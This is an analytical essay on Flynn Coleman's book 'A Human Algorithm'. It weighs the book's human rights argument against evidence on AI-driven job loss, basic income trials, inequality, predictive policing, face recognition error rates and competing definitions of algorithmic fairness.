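# Flynn Coleman on AI and human rights: work, inequality, surveillance and governance

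## Coleman's argument from human rights

Flynn Coleman is an international human rights lawyer and the author of *A Human Algorithm* (2019), a book for general readers about how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect work, wealth, privacy, equal treatment and political power. Coleman proposes that governments write laws to protect people from the technology, and that engineers build machines that themselves act on moral principles, which Coleman calls instilling values. Both proposals start from the idea of human rights, which holds that every person has a claim to certain things simply by being a person, and that governments have to secure them.

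Coleman came to AI from legal work on mass atrocities. The career history on Flynn Coleman's website includes law degrees from Berkeley and the London School of Economics, and work with the UN refugee agency and the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which tried crimes from the wars there in the 1990s. In *Flynn Coleman on a Human Algorithm*, a Getting Smart podcast episode from early in the Covid pandemic, Coleman described working years before on one of the first teams to try satellite imagery for humanitarian purposes. The team had to negotiate with the Russians for access to satellites, and then it needed a cloudless day. The pictures showed mass graves. The method had worked, but Coleman remembers thinking that "everyone was already dead and gone". After that, Coleman looked for technology that could stop abuses before they happened, and the search led to AI.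 Coleman calls the episode "one of the touch points", so it probably doesn't explain the whole career.

A record of a crime can still serve as evidence. After Bosnian Serb forces massacred some 8,000 Muslims at Srebrenica in July 1995, US intelligence satellites photographed the freshly dug ground. According to JusticeInfo's *Can satellite imagery still prove war crimes?*, these were the first satellite images that an international court, the Yugoslavia tribunal, accepted as evidence. Recording and preventing crimes are also less separate than Coleman's story suggests. Brookings' *Satellite imagery augments power and responsibility of human rights groups* describes how, with enough images over time, rights groups can find patterns, predict attacks and warn the likely attackers that someone is watching. It adds that this use perhaps raises the hardest ethical questions. This is awkward for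 Coleman, who wants machines that foresee atrocities but objects strongly to predictive policing, in which police forces use data to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. Both depend on the same ability to predict what people will do.

### The book

Counterpoint Press published the 336-page *A Human Algorithm* on 1 October 2019. Coleman told Getting Smart that the book took about two years to write, and that research from the start of the work was often out of date a year later. The table of contents, reproduced in Explore AI Ethics' *A Human Algorithm* (2019), lists an introduction and ten chapters. The first three cover the history of technology, the science of machine learning, and the narrow group of people who design these systems. The fourth, "Human Rights and Robot Rights", has sections on privacy, accountability, autonomous weapons and whether robots should have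 rights of their own. The fifth covers the threats of new kinds of war, biased and opaque systems, surveillance, and what Coleman calls "The End of Truth". The sixth is about the benefits of AI, and the seventh is about economics and politics, beginning with automation and the wealth gap. The last three discuss consciousness, empathy and the "digital soul".

One of the book's ten chapters covers human rights, and it also covers the rights of robots. In an interview, Seattle24x7's *A Human Algorithm*, Coleman agreed that the book is philosophical and added that it is "also a historical, scientific, political, and spiritual book". Its moral argument starts from human rights, but it is not a legal treatise, and most of the legal detail has to come from other sources.

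### What the framework asks of states and companies

The international human rights framework is the set of declarations, treaties and supervising bodies that governments have built since 1945. Its founding text, the *Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, has 30 articles and is not a treaty. The UN General Assembly adopted it in Paris on 10 December 1948 in response to what the United Nations calls the "calamities and barbarous acts" of the Second World War.

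Binding treaties followed in 1966, when the General Assembly adopted two covenants. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers rights such as privacy, fair trials and equality before the law, and a state that ratifies it must respect and secure them immediately. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, social security, living standards, health, education and the benefits of science. It requires each state only to take steps, as far as its resources allow, towards realising these rights in full over time. Under both covenants, a state must not violate the rights itself and must stop others, including companies, from violating them. Expert committees review each state's record but cannot force a government to change its conduct.

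But companies, not states, build most AI, and the covenants do not bind companies directly. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to address this gap. Under the Principles, a company should avoid harming people's rights, check its own operations and business partners for such harm, act on what it finds, and help repair damage it has caused. The Principles create no new legal duties. Yuval Shany, a professor who has written a white paper on AI and human rights, judges that hopes of holding technology companies accountable for violations "remain largely unmet".

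Five articles of the Declaration relate most directly to the effects of AI that worry Coleman. Coleman cites no article numbers in the published argument, so the right-hand column of this table is an interpretation of that argument.

| Article | What it promises | Where AI bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Equality before the law, and equal protection against discrimination | Police and court systems that make more mistakes about some groups than others |
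| 12 | No arbitrary interference with privacy, family, home or correspondence | Face recognition and the mass collection of personal data |
| 23 | Work, free choice of employment, fair pay and protection against unemployment | Automation of people's jobs |
| 25 | An adequate standard of living, and security for those who lose their livelihood | Lower incomes for people whose work machines take over |
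| 27 | A share in scientific advancement and its benefits | Whether the gains from AI reach the public or only its owners |

The articles do not all have the same legal force. The first covenant covers equality and privacy, and the second covers the other three rights. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, ratified the first covenant in 1992 but has never ratified the second. China has ratified the second but only signed the first. An American who loses a job to a machine can therefore cite article 23 of the Declaration, but the United States is not bound by the covenant that would give that article legal force. In China, privacy lacks this treaty protection. A human rights argument about AI is therefore weakest on employment in the United States and on surveillance in China, the two leading AI powers, though these are the places where each argument seems most needed.

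### The argument, step by step

Coleman's clearest short statement of the argument is an article that appeared seven weeks after the book, The Next Web's *We can't just regulate — we must teach our AIs values* (2019). It goes roughly like this:

1. All people have equal and intrinsic worth. Coleman quotes the physician Paul Farmer, who traced all that is wrong with the world to "the idea that some lives matter less".
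2. The international human rights framework is the best modern attempt to bind everyone to that principle.
3. The people who drafted it, in the wake of the atomic bomb, did not anticipate machines that would do our thinking for us.
4. Societies make such promises more readily than they enforce them, and can slide backwards even after a victory. Coleman's example is the segregation that followed the end of slavery in the United States.
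5. Standards for AI will therefore not be enough. People need further protection, and the machines themselves need values.

Few readers will dispute the first step, and the second is a fair claim about history. The third is true, but less follows from it than Coleman suggests. The drafters mostly described what people should have and left open what might threaten it. "Protection against unemployment" applies whether a worker loses a job to a recession or to a machine. According to the WNY Peace Center's *Article 23*, Latin American and Communist delegates shaped the final text of that article, and the Soviet Union pressed for heavier obligations than it got. The delegates disagreed about how much had to be done for people out of work, and the same question arises when software causes the unemployment.

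Coleman's argument is stronger where AI can reach something that older technology could not. In a passage from the book quoted in Porchlight Books' *A Human Algorithm* (2019), Coleman writes that people will need to secure "our mental privacy and cognitive liberty". Cognitive liberty means freedom of thought and sovereignty over one's own consciousness. Article 18 of the Declaration protects freedom of thought, but its drafters had in mind governments that punish people for their beliefs. A system that infers what someone is thinking, or steers it without forbidding anything, is a different threat, so the case for a new protection looks good.

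The fourth step is the strongest, because the committees cannot compel compliance, great powers leave covenants unratified and companies may ignore the principles. Weak enforcement is a reason to put values into machines, but it is at least as good a reason to strengthen enforcement, and some later writers on AI and human rights have argued for that. *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems* (Kriebitz and Corrigan, 2025) calls for a comprehensive framework under international law. Governments also began to act sooner than Coleman's article might suggest. Exactly three months after it came out, the European Commission issued a White Paper on AI. An introductory note in EJIL: Talk!'s *Human Rights in the Era of Automation and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes it as the first such policy paper from a global power to include human rights protections in significant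 detail, though a policy paper is still far from enforcement.

Coleman sees a role for law as well as values. Counterpoint Press, the publisher of *A Human Algorithm*, describes laws and oversight on the book's page as "equally important" to values in machines, and Coleman told Seattle24x7 that climate protocols, constitutional amendments and the bans on chemical and nuclear weapons could serve as models for AI treaties. The article for The Next Web puts more weight on values. In it, Coleman suggests that leaders who cannot agree on regulation may still manage to agree on values, and that better policy will follow once they do. Coleman cites the feeble legislative response to climate change as evidence of political paralysis, although the interview offers climate protocols as a model. Coleman does say that we should study past failures along with successes, which removes the contradiction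 but doesn't explain why a treaty on AI would fare better than the ones on climate. The enforcement problem also remains, because someone would still have to make companies put the agreed values into their machines.

### The dispute over optimism

Reviewers mostly liked the book but disagreed about its hopefulness. The least persuaded was the anonymous Publishers Weekly reviewer, who in *A Human Algorithm* (2019) called its view of the future "relentlessly, if unconvincingly, optimistic" but allowed that it had enough "facts and color to compensate". By the reviewer's account, Coleman expects AI to replace some 45% of American jobs and soon overtake human intelligence, and reports that most leaders in the field have had almost no training in the ethics of what they are making. The reviewer did not see how Coleman could believe this and still hold that sentient machines can be fairer, more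 moral and more empathetic than the people who build them.

Kirkus Reviews' *A Human Algorithm* was kinder. Its reviewer found the book "earnest" and "meaty", and treated its conjecture as unavoidable in a book about the future. Randall Amster's review in the New York Journal of Books, *A Human Algorithm*, was warmer still, and urged the people who write algorithms to read the book. But Amster also makes what may be the more damaging criticism, that the book's main shortcoming is leaving open exactly how to achieve its vision. Coleman wants a wider public to help decide what values AI should have, but skilled teams of designers depend for their profits on keeping that public distracted. Amster suspects that we are "not actually afraid enough", whereas Coleman thinks we are unready.

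Coleman does not seem to have answered these reviews directly. The closest to a reply was on the Getting Smart podcast, when the host asked whether AI would be the best thing we ever invented or the biggest threat we ever faced. Coleman said of being hopeful, "I don't think we can afford not to be," and called optimism in bad times a kind of rebellion, but also said that the future probably lies somewhere in the middle. The book itself is less optimistic than the Publishers Weekly review implies. Coleman writes "We could yet fail" in an extract, Literary Hub's *Can Fiction Introduce Empathy Into AI?*

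This only partly answers the Publishers Weekly reviewer, who doubted that success was likely. The danger of despair is a reason to act as though success were possible, but it is not evidence that success is likely. Some outcomes do depend on whether people try, however, and in those cases hope can help to bring them about. If Coleman's optimism is a decision about how to act, a reviewer who reads it as a forecast has partly misunderstood it.

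Coleman's article for The Next Web ends with a list of things that nobody knew were possible until someone tried them: seaworthy ships, electric current, breaking the Enigma code and reaching the moon. The list includes only successes and omits failures such as perpetual motion machines, which inventors tried for centuries to build. Shipbuilders could also lose a ship and build a better one, but Coleman insists that we will have very little time to adjust to AI, which leaves less room for learning by failure. The list doesn't address Amster's worry either, since a frightened public might do more than a hopeful one.

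To answer the reviewers, the book would need a believable plan for reaching the future it describes, and Coleman thinks it has one. On the podcast, Coleman said chapter seven sets out "in pretty specific detail" how to change economic and political systems. The chapter covers topics from universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone, whether or not they work) to the quarterly reporting that keeps companies focused on short-term profit. Amster had read the whole book, including that chapter, and still asked how these changes would happen.

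## Automation, jobs and the distribution of wealth

In the Seattle24x7 interview, Coleman said that machines will first take over particular activities within people's jobs, but will gradually become able to do many entire jobs, and that employers will find it cheaper to retrain a machine than to employ a person. Coleman thinks we are "woefully unprepared" for this, partly because our economic thinking lags behind both the technology and what we now understand about human behaviour.

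Coleman pictures a happy life after automation, provided that societies share wealth and resources more equitably. People would then be "defined less by what we do, and more by who we are", with time to be curious and creative. Without that sharing, the same machines could leave many people with neither work nor income.

On the Getting Smart podcast, Coleman proposed "the proper use" of universal basic income, a change to companies' quarterly reporting, and reform of the two-party politics that Coleman blames for deadlock. Coleman did not say how large the income should be, who would pay for it, or what would count as proper use, and gave similarly little detail about the other proposals.

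The idea about quarterly reporting has at least been tried in Britain, which required listed companies to report quarterly from 2007 to 2014. Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal (2017), in *Impact of Reporting Frequency on UK Public Companies*, found that the rule had no material effect on how much companies invested, and that most of them kept reporting quarterly after it ended. Short-term thinking may be a real problem, but dropping the requirement looks like a weak way to reduce it.

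### Coleman's figures and their sources

Coleman told Seattle24x7 that automation might affect as much as 47 percent of the activities within jobs, and that two Oxford researchers believe 45 percent of US employment is at risk. The two figures appear to be swapped. The Oxford researchers, Frey and Osborne, put the share of employment at risk at 47 percent in *The Future of Employment* (2013). The 45 percent figure comes from McKinsey Quarterly's *Four fundamentals of workplace automation* (2015) and refers to activities. The Publishers Weekly reviewer found a figure of 45 percent of American jobs in Coleman's book, and it may have the same origin.

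The studies' figures differ by only two percentage points, which hardly matters, but the studies measured different things. Frey and Osborne labelled by hand the 70 occupations they felt most confident about as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to reproduce those labels from nine features of the work, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for all 702 occupations in their data. Occupations that scored above 0.7 employed 47 percent of American workers. The model reproduced the hand labels well, which shows that the two researchers had judged consistently, but not that they had judged correctly. They thought computers might be able to do these jobs within "perhaps a decade or two", and they didn't try to forecast which new jobs would appear in the meantime.

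McKinsey's researchers divided work into about 2,000 activities and concluded that existing technology could automate 45 percent of them but fully automate fewer than 5 percent of occupations. They expected most jobs to change and few to disappear. They also estimated that another 13 percent of activities could be automated once machines handled language as well as the median person, which today's language models arguably do. McKinsey's study supports Coleman's first stage, in which machines take over tasks, but gives little support to the second.

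Coleman also cited a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers by a team from Oxford and Yale, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Coleman gave most of its forecast dates correctly: 2024 for translation, 2031 for retail work, 2049 for writing a bestseller and 2053 for surgery. But Coleman gave 2027 for high school essays. The survey's date for essays was 2026, and 2027 was its date for driving a truck.

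The translation forecast was also more modest than it sounds. The machine only had to match someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating, for most kinds of text and most popular languages. Systems had probably reached that standard by 2024, so the forecast was about right. Professional quality is a higher standard, and the organisers of the main annual machine translation contest subtitled their 2024 findings "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet" (LLM stands for large language model and MT for machine translation). The essay milestone, a history essay that would earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors, came earlier than forecast. *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (Herbold and colleagues, 2023) found that teachers rated ChatGPT's argumentative essays on school topics above students' essays. The surveyed researchers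 were least accurate about mathematics. They expected it to take about 43 years for machines to routinely prove publishable theorems. By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems of that standard, though people still usually chose the problems.

The forecasts for jobs are much less reliable. Grace and colleagues asked some experts when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answer gave a 50% chance within 45 years. They asked others nearly the same question, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the answer was 122 years. Since a change in wording can move the forecast by 77 years, these dates are weak evidence of when whole jobs will disappear.

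### What has happened to jobs so far

The best-known evidence comes from the payroll records of millions of American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, summarise the August 2026 revision of their study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* They compare occupations by their exposure to AI, which depends on how well AI can do the tasks a job involves. Chandar (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Trends*, lists proofreaders, court reporters and mathematicians among the most exposed occupations. Frey and Osborne had used mathematicians as an example of work that would be hard to automate.

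Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread loss of jobs across the economy, but employment of the youngest workers has fallen in occupations more exposed to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in those occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace, compared with a gap of 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people, and there is little sign that they are dismissing more. The declines are concentrated where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to help with their own work.

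Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap persists when they exclude technology firms and account for rising interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the gap emerged before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a national survey to examine whether AI had harmed recent graduates' employment. They compared graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work, with graduates in the previous four summers, older graduates and young people without degrees. Unemployment among recent graduates had not risen significantly in any of these comparisons, even when Fairlie and Wu included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking or had not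 yet started.

Both studies could be right. A graduate who can't get work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from the exposed occupation in the payroll data but doesn't count as unemployed. This would still be a loss, since the graduate may earn less and miss the experience that leads to a better job. French evidence fits this explanation. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the French central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations, while total employment at firms that use AI intensively looks much like employment elsewhere.

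Asking workers directly gives smaller numbers. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6 percent said they had got a job that didn't exist before AI. But if AI mainly affects hiring, a poll like this will miss most of the effect, because workers can't report losing jobs that employers never advertised.

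Call centres are a good test of Coleman's second stage, because chatbots answer routine questions well. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year before. The decline started in rich countries. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who leave move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

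The situation is quite different in the Philippines, one of the industry's largest centres. The country's contact centre association counts 1.68 million full-time employees and reports headline growth of 4 percent, according to Ayeng (2026) in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, told Fortune that the technology "supposed to shrink the industry is fueling its expansion", as Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. The Philippine figures come from a trade body with an interest in good news, and they include other outsourced office work. Still, they needn't conflict with the global ones, since companies can cut call centre jobs in rich countries and move some of the remaining work to cheaper ones. The growth may not last. Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, reports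 that the industry's revenue is still rising while its job growth slows, and according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the difficulty is creating enough entry-level openings.

There is some evidence for Coleman's first stage and very little so far for the second. The "coming automation tsunami" mentioned in the interview hasn't arrived. The people losing out seem to be mostly those looking for their first job.

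### Will new work replace the old?

Many economists think technology will create new jobs to replace those it eliminates. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, argue that technology takes tasks away from people but also creates new ones in which people have the advantage. It also makes products cheaper, so customers buy more and firms need more workers for the tasks that remain. Autor and colleagues, in *New Frontiers*, estimate that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. Nobody in 1940 could have listed those jobs, so our failure to name the jobs of 2060 is no evidence that there will be none. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment is rising where AI helps workers, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory would predict.

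It would be hard to dismiss this case on the evidence of the last four years.

Coleman would probably reply that if retraining a machine is cheaper than hiring a person, the new tasks may go to machines as well. Earlier machines could each do only a few things, so displaced workers could move to other tasks. A technology that learns most kinds of task might leave them fewer alternatives. Autor and colleagues themselves find that automation has eroded the demand for labour faster since 1980, while the creation of new work has not sped up to match.

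The optimistic case also does not settle who gains or how soon. Frey and Osborne recount that William Lee invented a knitting machine in 1589, and that Elizabeth I refused to patent it because it would make beggars of her subjects. Later governments supported mechanization, and living standards eventually rose a great deal, but historians disagree about how long workers waited to benefit. One estimate that Frey and Osborne cite has British working-class living standards improving by less than 15 percent between 1770 and 1870, though other estimates are much higher.

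Recent data show signs of a similar problem. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found no detectable effect of AI on employment, but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in the occupations that use it most. The decline was 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, with no significant effect for top earners. They suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. The question is unsettled, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the adjustment is in employment rather than base pay. If Edlich and Slok are right, AI can widen the gap between rich and poor even when employment doesn't fall.

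### What a basic income trial can tell us

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that OpenAI head Sam Altman helped start, ran the largest American test of regular cash payments in recent years. From late 2020 it gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A comparison group of 2,000 got $50 a month. OpenResearch assigned people to the groups at random, so differences between the groups should come from the money.

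In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Leisure took up the largest share of the freed time. Recipients did not get better jobs, and there was no clear overall increase in education or training. Most recipients did not stop working, contrary to critics' fear that people would if the state paid them. The results also give little support to Coleman's hope that free time would go into "dreaming, inventing and exploring", though an extra 1.3 hours a week leaves little time for such pursuits.

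The trial can't show what would happen if most people had no work to go back to. Its recipients could still find jobs, and most of them had one. They knew the money would stop after three years, which gave them a good reason to keep working. They were also too few to affect wages, rents or prices in their towns, and nobody had to raise taxes to pay them. The $12,000 a year was a useful addition to a low wage but a poor replacement for a salary. A basic income for an economy without enough jobs would have to be far larger, and the hard questions are who owns the machines and how much of the income from them a government can tax.

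### A minimum for everyone, and no maximum

If a government solved those problems and everyone had enough to live on, human rights would be satisfied however rich the owners became, according to the historian Samuel Moyn's argument in *Not Enough* (2018). Moyn distinguishes sufficiency, which means that everyone has enough, from equality, which limits how far apart people's wealth may be. Social and economic rights concern sufficiency. He imagines a society in which one man owns everything but provides enough for everyone else, so that everyone's basic rights are met despite the most extreme inequality possible.

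This example is far-fetched for most economies, but much less so for the one Coleman describes, in which machines do most of the work and a basic income supports the people they replace. A few owners of AI could pay for a decent minimum and keep the rest. Moyn complains that human rights grew popular while governments were giving up on equality, and that they offered no means of resisting the change. Moyn doesn't think human rights are wrong, or that they caused the rise in inequality since the 1970s.

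Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty from 2014 to 2020, gave what is probably the best answer from within the human rights field. In a 2015 report to the Human Rights Council, Alston conceded that the human rights movement had neglected inequality, and argued that extreme inequality itself threatens rights. Rich people can buy political influence and use it to keep taxes low, and public schools, hospitals and courts then decline. Moyn's generous owner would be under no pressure to stay generous. Alston wanted human rights bodies to take up taxation and redistribution, and to recognise a limit to how much inequality is compatible with equal dignity. In a 2017 report, Alston urged them to take basic income seriously too.

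This reply gives anyone who cares about rights a reason to worry about great fortunes, and it probably covers most existing inequality. But it relies mostly on the harm that inequality does to other things. If the owner's payments were secure and the courts and elections stayed fair, only Alston's appeal to dignity would remain, and Alston didn't say where the limit lies. A special rapporteur's recommendations are also not binding.

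Human rights law supports some of Coleman's aims better than others. The rights to social security and an adequate standard of living clearly support an income for people whose jobs disappear, though they do not require that income to be universal. Rights law also supports help in finding other work. It fits less comfortably with a society that has moved beyond jobs, because the covenant on economic and social rights commits governments to pursue full employment, and providing an income does not satisfy the right to work. The right to share in the benefits of science comes closest to supporting a claim on the profits of AI, but it does not require the share to be equal or even large.

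Coleman's central condition is that wealth be "distributed more equitably". Where this means more than a decent minimum, it needs a separate argument. Coleman's premise that all people have equal worth is a starting point. To justify a limit on wealth, Coleman would also have to show that people cannot live as equals when a few of them own the machines that support everybody else.

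## Surveillance and biased algorithms

When police forces, courts or employers use software to judge people, its mistakes can harm some groups more than others, which threatens the equality before the law set out in article 7 of the Universal Declaration. Coleman told Seattle24x7 that technology is not born biased but "inherits it from those who code, program and design it". Coleman thinks these people are too alike. At Stanford, for example, 70 percent of computer science majors were male.

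*AI*, The Irish Times' extract from the book, gives two examples. Siri, Cortana and Alexa had female voices, while IBM's Watson, which Coleman describes as more powerful and advanced, had a male one. In 2015, a man reported that Google's photo software had labelled him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. Google responded by no longer using the gorilla label. Coleman thinks it should have found a better way to label every living thing correctly.

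Coleman's remedy is moral imagination, the habit of seeking out what is good and solving problems creatively and fairly. In practice, this means involving a wider range of people, including more women and people of colour, people of different ages, abilities and viewpoints, and outsiders such as anthropologists, activists and human rights advocates.

The two examples probably have different causes. Somebody chose the assistants' voices, and a colleague could have objected. Google's software insulted users unintentionally, probably because it had learned from too few photographs of Black people and Google had not tested it enough on them. A Black engineer trying it out on family photographs might well have caught the error without being any less prejudiced than the rest of the team.

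### Biased programmers or biased data?

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested Coleman's explanation directly. They asked about 400 machine learning engineers to write software that would predict people's maths scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Some engineers, chosen at random, got data from a representative sample. The rest got data with realistic gaps in who it covered. Some of this second group also got a reminder about bias, either alone or with a short technical guide to correcting it. Cowgill and colleagues then ran each program on 20,000 new people whose real scores they knew.

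Most of the bias in the programs' predictions came from the data. Female and minority engineers, and those who scored low on a psychological test of implicit bias, did not write less biased programs than other engineers. Reminding engineers about bias made their programs' predictions more accurate but hardly less biased. A guide to reducing bias helped the engineers who understood it, but most did not follow it.

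One result does favour mixed teams. Programs written by two different men tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging their outputs kept the errors, while averaging the outputs of a man's program and a woman's cancelled some of them out. This is a good reason to hire a wider range of people, though it differs from Coleman's.

The experiment can't rule out a larger role for the makers. Only about 5 percent of the engineers were Black or Latino, and all of them received a ready-made task and ready-made data. Real teams also decide what to predict, what data to collect and when a product is good enough to release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a 2011 study in which Western face recognition software did better on white faces and East Asian software did better on East Asian ones, probably because of the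 photographs each had learned from. So who makes a system does seem to matter, mainly because it affects whose faces go into the data.

Bias also depends on what users want from a system. British police compare images of suspects with about 19 million custody photographs. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under, so they raised the similarity score required for a match. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that this greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later. The programmers and the training data did not change during this time. At one of the less strict settings,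 according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, the rate of false matches was 0.04 percent for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. The government points out that trained officers check every match, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

### Lists of suspects and face recognition

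Coleman is especially critical of predictive policing, or "pre-crime" AI. In the Seattle24x7 interview, Coleman said it often targets innocent people because they know an offender or live in a poor neighbourhood. Coleman added that police who use AI to list potential criminals, in places such as Chicago, New Orleans and the United Kingdom, are failing to identify people accurately "at all if they have black skin".

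This answer conflates two technologies, and the evidence against each is different. A list of likely offenders predicts what known people will do, while face recognition is used to identify unknown people. The interviewer had already mixed the two in the question, which included a figure of 117 million Americans in police face recognition networks.

In a 2013 pilot, Chicago police used records of joint arrests to make a list of 426 people at the highest risk of gun violence, and left district commanders to decide what to do about them. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions Put Into Practice*, compared these people with similar people who were not on the list. Being on the list did not change a person's chance of being the victim of a shooting or homicide, but it did make the police more likely to arrest them for a shooting. Some officers may have treated the list as a source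 of suspects for unsolved cases.

The department later scored everyone it had arrested in the previous four years, 399,412 people by July 2018. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that a person with one arrest for a non-violent misdemeanour could have a score, while a gunshot victim with no arrests had none. Arrests counted even when a court had acquitted the person. The scores went nearly two and a half years without an update. One district commander believed about 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, although the department had confirmed only 16.3 percent as members. Chicago ended the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after Coleman's book came out.

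Coleman was right about guilt by association, at least for the early versions of the list. The last versions did not use people's neighbourhoods, although arrests depend partly on where police patrol. The racial make-up of the people with scores matched that of people arrested in Chicago, so a more diverse team of programmers using the same records would probably have produced much the same list.

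Saunders and colleagues note that a person at "very high risk" of homicide might have a risk of only 1 percent a year, so nearly all the warnings from such lists would be false alarms. Some scholars defend the lists, replying that wrongly flagging someone is likely to do less harm than missing a real offender. How much harm a wrong flag does depends on what the police do next. An offer of help from social services does an innocent person little harm, but in Chicago a referral could also lead to harsher charges at the next arrest.

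The evidence on face recognition supports Coleman's general point but not the words "at all". The main evidence comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. In December 2019 NIST reported that when software compared two photographs, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, though some software from Asia was again an exception. *Gender Shades*, an influential 2018 study, is weaker evidence here because it tested software that guesses a person's gender, not software that identifies people.

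NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) still shows more false matches for African and Asian faces and for women, though some systems do much better than others. It attributes the gap to developers not training on diverse data and not training their systems to make false matches equally rare in every group. The Federation of American Scientists calculates from NIST's data that the ten best systems made on average about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans.

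Systems have become far more accurate overall, so two error rates can differ by a large ratio even when both are very small. But with the best system of March 2025, the false match rate was still about 1 in 50 for West African women over 65, compared with about 1 in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. These tests also used good photographs, and errors are much more common with surveillance footage. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, however, says that the racial gap in practice is only about 1.5 to 1.

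By March 2026, mistaken facial recognition matches had contributed to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, mostly of Black people. The software was not solely to blame. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although footage showed the suspect was not pregnant.

### Why equal treatment does not settle which algorithm is fair

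Better data would not end every dispute about bias, because equal treatment can mean more than one thing. Suppose a court uses software to predict who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 defendants each. In group A, 500 people will reoffend, and in group B, 200 will. In each group, the software flags 70 percent of the people who will reoffend, and 70 percent of the people it flags do reoffend. The software is equally accurate for both groups by these two measures, but it wrongly flags 30 percent of the people in group A who will not reoffend, compared with 7.5 percent in group B.

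| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 140 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged by mistake | 150 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

The false positive rate is the share of people who will not reoffend whom the software wrongly flags. The general formula is:

False positive rate = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

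Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and TPR (true positive rate) is the share of reoffenders whom the software flags. PPV and TPR are both 0.7 in each group, so only p/(1−p) differs. It is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so people who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

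In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, a risk score used in American courts called COMPAS had wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Its maker replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either race. Both claims could be true because the recorded reoffending rates of the two groups differed.

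A right to equal treatment supports both sides. An innocent defendant in group A can fairly object to the higher risk of a false flag. But to bring group A's rate down to 7.5 percent while keeping PPV at 0.7, the software would have to catch only 17.5 percent of the group's reoffenders instead of 70 percent, and the future victims of those it missed could fairly object too. The conflict disappears only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. Estimates of p can also be biased, because courts usually know only who was arrested again, and heavier policing of one group can make its reoffending rate look higher than it is.

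Coleman's call for more voices is more persuasive as a way to decide which mistakes to tolerate than as a way to fix biased code. That decision is a moral one, and programmers have no special authority to make it. Defendants and victims of crime should have a say.

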